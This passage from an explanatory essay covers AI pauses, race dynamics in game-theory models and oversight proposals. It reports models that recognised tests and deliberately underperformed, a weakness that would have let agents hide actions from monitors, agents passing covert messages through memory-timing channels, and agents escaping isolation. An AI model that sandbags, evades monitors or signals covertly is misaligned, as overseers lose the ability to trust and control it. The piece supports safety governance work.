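Earlier pauses don't seem to have made later ones harder. OpenAI's September pause was broader than its August one and began about a month after the company announced the first, and no incident prompted Anthropic's November delay. But this is a weak test of the cry-wolf effect, because both OpenAI pauses followed real escapes, not false alarms. Anthropic's delay will be a better test. If the company finds nothing alarming by January, some investors may conclude that it wasted six weeks. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he will extend the delay if he isn't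 satisfied with progress on security. Smaller experiments are continuing and will make up part of the lost time.

### Why a company hesitates to stop alone

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its stated reason concerned what happens when one developer pauses to add safety measures and others continue. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

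Anthropic made this decision before any of the pauses in the table, so neither false alarms nor the cost of an earlier pause explains it. The decision also did not depend on thinking the danger was small. A company can fully believe a warning and still expect that stopping alone would do no good.

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) supports that expectation with an economic model. In the model, each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In an illustrative version with three companies, the most dangerous period of rapid progress lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule. If only one company holds back, the race doesn't slow, because the others still gain as much from speeding up. The figures depend on how Gan set up the model and aren't a forecast. Amodei seems to agree with the general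 point, since he now says voluntary measures aren't enough and asks for a federal law.

Governments may reason in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### Two laboratories with private warnings

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines how competition affects warnings when two laboratories each have a private early-warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

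The model's first result is a "hysteresis trap". A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. For example, a heater that switches on at 18 degrees and off at 20 may be either on or off at 19, depending on which of those two temperatures the room last reached. In the model, laboratories that fear falling behind their competitors set their thresholds for action so high that even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action.

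As a simplified example, suppose a laboratory would lose 10 units by doing a safety project, plus another 30 if its rival keeps racing, but the project would prevent a disaster in which it would lose 100. The laboratory should act only if the chance of disaster is above 40 per cent when it expects its rival to race, or above 10 per cent when it expects its rival to stop too. If both laboratories receive evidence that the chance is 25 per cent, their response depends on where they begin. They will keep racing if they are already racing, but will stay stopped if they have already stopped, provided that neither could gain by restarting first.

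The second result concerns laboratories that disclose only their most alarming evidence. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 independent tests on a model, and a harmless model has a 10 per cent chance of an alarming result on each. About 88 per cent of harmless models will then give at least one alarming result. A rival who sees a single alarming result, and knows that the sender would benefit if the rival slowed down, has little reason to believe there is a danger. The rival could judge the danger much better by seeing all 20 results.

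According to the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A laboratory far ahead of the others may be the first to see a danger, but its warning would be less credible because its rivals are further from being able to check it.

### Whether a limited disaster would slow a race

A preprint from December 2025, revised the following May, makes a stronger claim. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a limited disaster would not slow a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at all intellectual work. Two players race. Deploying AGI costs *I*. With probability π it is safe and the winner gains *V*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, the two outcomes are worth

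leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, no matter how large *D* is.

Suppose *I* is 10 and π is 50 per cent. Each player then deploys once AGI is worth more than 20. If *D* is 100, deploying is worth the risk to the leader only when AGI is worth more than 120. Between 20 and 120, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", each player expects to lose by deploying but does so anyway, because it expects to lose more by following. If a limited disaster convinces both players that *D* is 200, the upper limit rises to 220, but both still deploy once AGI is worth more than 20.

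A disaster can even speed up the race. Suppose each player thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 46 per cent. If *D* rises from 100 to 200, each player will deploy at 4 instead of 12, because it is more anxious to keep its rival from going first.

The result depends on assuming that a player who waits can't prevent the catastrophe, because the rival will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, both can hold back safely if the cost of catastrophe (*D*) exceeds the advantage of going first, so a disaster that raises *D* could end the race. Tan replies that the real race has already started.

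Tan also assumes that a limited disaster would change only players' beliefs about *D*, but it might persuade them that safe AGI is harder to build than they had thought. If π fell from 50 to 25 per cent, the value at which they deploy would double from 20 to 40 in Tan's formula. Tan accepts that a disaster could have an indirect effect by leading governments to make developers liable or to share the winner's gains. The argument is therefore good evidence that fear alone may not stop a race, but weaker evidence that a limited disaster would change nothing. The pauses of 2026 fit this narrower reading, since incidents led companies to stop, though only for weeks.

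### How AI differs from a surprise attack

Most AI warnings name no date, so the people who give them avoid losing credibility as Major Sas did when the day he had named passed without an attack. But this also means that governments will get no message like Marwan's to force a decision, and they can always wait another month.

Evidence about AI arrives continuously, in tests and small incidents, so officials can check forecasts about AI, like those about tornadoes, far more often than predictions of war. That makes it easier to learn which sources to trust, but also to get used to a gradual rise in danger, as Israeli soldiers did with the Hamas trucks along the Gaza border.

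Military analysts know roughly what an army must do before it attacks, but nobody has a comparable list of what would precede an AI catastrophe. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* notes that any early-warning system depends on a model that predicts outcomes, and it offers its own model only as a proof of concept. Without a tested model, officials are more likely to miss a real warning sign and to read too much into a harmless one.

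The people who warn about AI often sell it, which makes them less credible, but they can also act on a warning themselves. Unlike a spy in Berlin, who could only report the German plan, OpenAI's staff could shut down the agents. A company's warning is most believable when acting on it delays the company's own product.

An AI system may hide signs of danger from the people watching it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites research in which leading models recognized a test and deliberately did badly on it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models. A pass should lower the estimate to about 2 per cent. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognize it and behave well, a pass should lower the estimate only to about 6 per cent. In this example, a pass is still evidence of safety,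 but it is less reassuring than it looks, as silence from Israel's listening devices was in 1973. Concealment also gives alarmists an excuse, because someone who treats good behaviour as proof of deception can never be proved wrong.

### Evidence that incidents have increased concern

Events after July are the best argument against expecting a cry-wolf effect with AI. Several leading safety researchers signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was important to start building tools to coordinate that pace across companies and countries. Members of the US Congress called for new measures, including an AI Kill Switch Act, according to *OpenAI tightens controls its new model over cybersecurity risks*, a report on Congressman Ted Lieu's website.

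These reactions suggest that a real incident can restore attention even after critics have dismissed the warnings for years. However, they come mostly from people who were already following the subject, and calling for action is much easier than pausing. They also followed an event that nobody could deny, and a warning based only on a company's private tests would be easier to dismiss.

### Safeguards that carry over

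Thresholds set in advance had some success in 2026. OpenAI's written policy committed it to pausing development if a model became "Critical" for hacking, and in August it paused much of its work on Astra when it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. But a company can rewrite its own rules when they become burdensome, as Anthropic did in February. OpenAI is also revising its policy, though it says it aims to broaden it. Thresholds set by law or an outside body are harder for a company to abandon.

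Outside evaluators can help when evidence is private, because a rival or a minister doesn't have to take the company's word. In October METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes, so outsiders still had to trust the company about them. Amodei has proposed that independent assessors work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

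OpenAI has also used a graded limit. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that when the company resumed training on 1 October, it kept its most advanced models off the live internet and gave them stored copies of web pages to practise on. Such a limit can stay in place for months, which a full pause probably can't. It isn't perfect, though. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents in separate environments passed messages to each other through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory.

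Mehta's proposal, published in July 2026, combines several of these ideas for models that companies use internally. In the first layer, company staff, outside researchers and government testers report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government coordinator. The coordinator passes each report to specialists who already have a plan for that kind of problem. This is meant to prevent failures like OpenAI's in May, when an early sign didn't reach the people who could stop the tests. The coordinator could also notice when the same weakness appeared at two companies.

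The second layer borrows from banking rules, which require banks to hold more capital when they take more risk. A model would face stricter limits, such as tighter isolation, slower release or an independent audit, depending on three scores:

- its potential to do damage, calculated by multiplying its computing power, its autonomy and its reach
- how many hours experts have spent trying to break it
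- how consistently it behaves safely under pressure

Mehta weights testing hours by the tester's independence and access. Under the proposal's illustrative access weights, 1,000 hours of testing through a model's public interface count as only 200, and 300 hours with full access count for more. Mehta also sets a minimum for the reach of very capable models, so that a sandboxed model doesn't appear harmless. The Hugging Face agents, which were supposed to be isolated, are a good reason for this minimum.

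The limits would tighten automatically if a model crossed a preset danger threshold or if the whole industry advanced quickly, and would relax when progress slowed. Mehta thinks rules that visibly relax are more likely to survive changes of government, and they should also make repeated precautions easier to bear. But measured progress could also slow because companies were concealing their results, which Mehta recognizes as a risk of any rule that penalizes progress.

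The proposal has not been tried, and no American agency has the power to require these reports. Companies could also manipulate the scores, as banks have done with their measures of risk. Mehta suggests standard scoring tables, outside audits and penalties for misreporting, and wants to test the system in exercises that measure how long a report takes to reach someone who acts on it.
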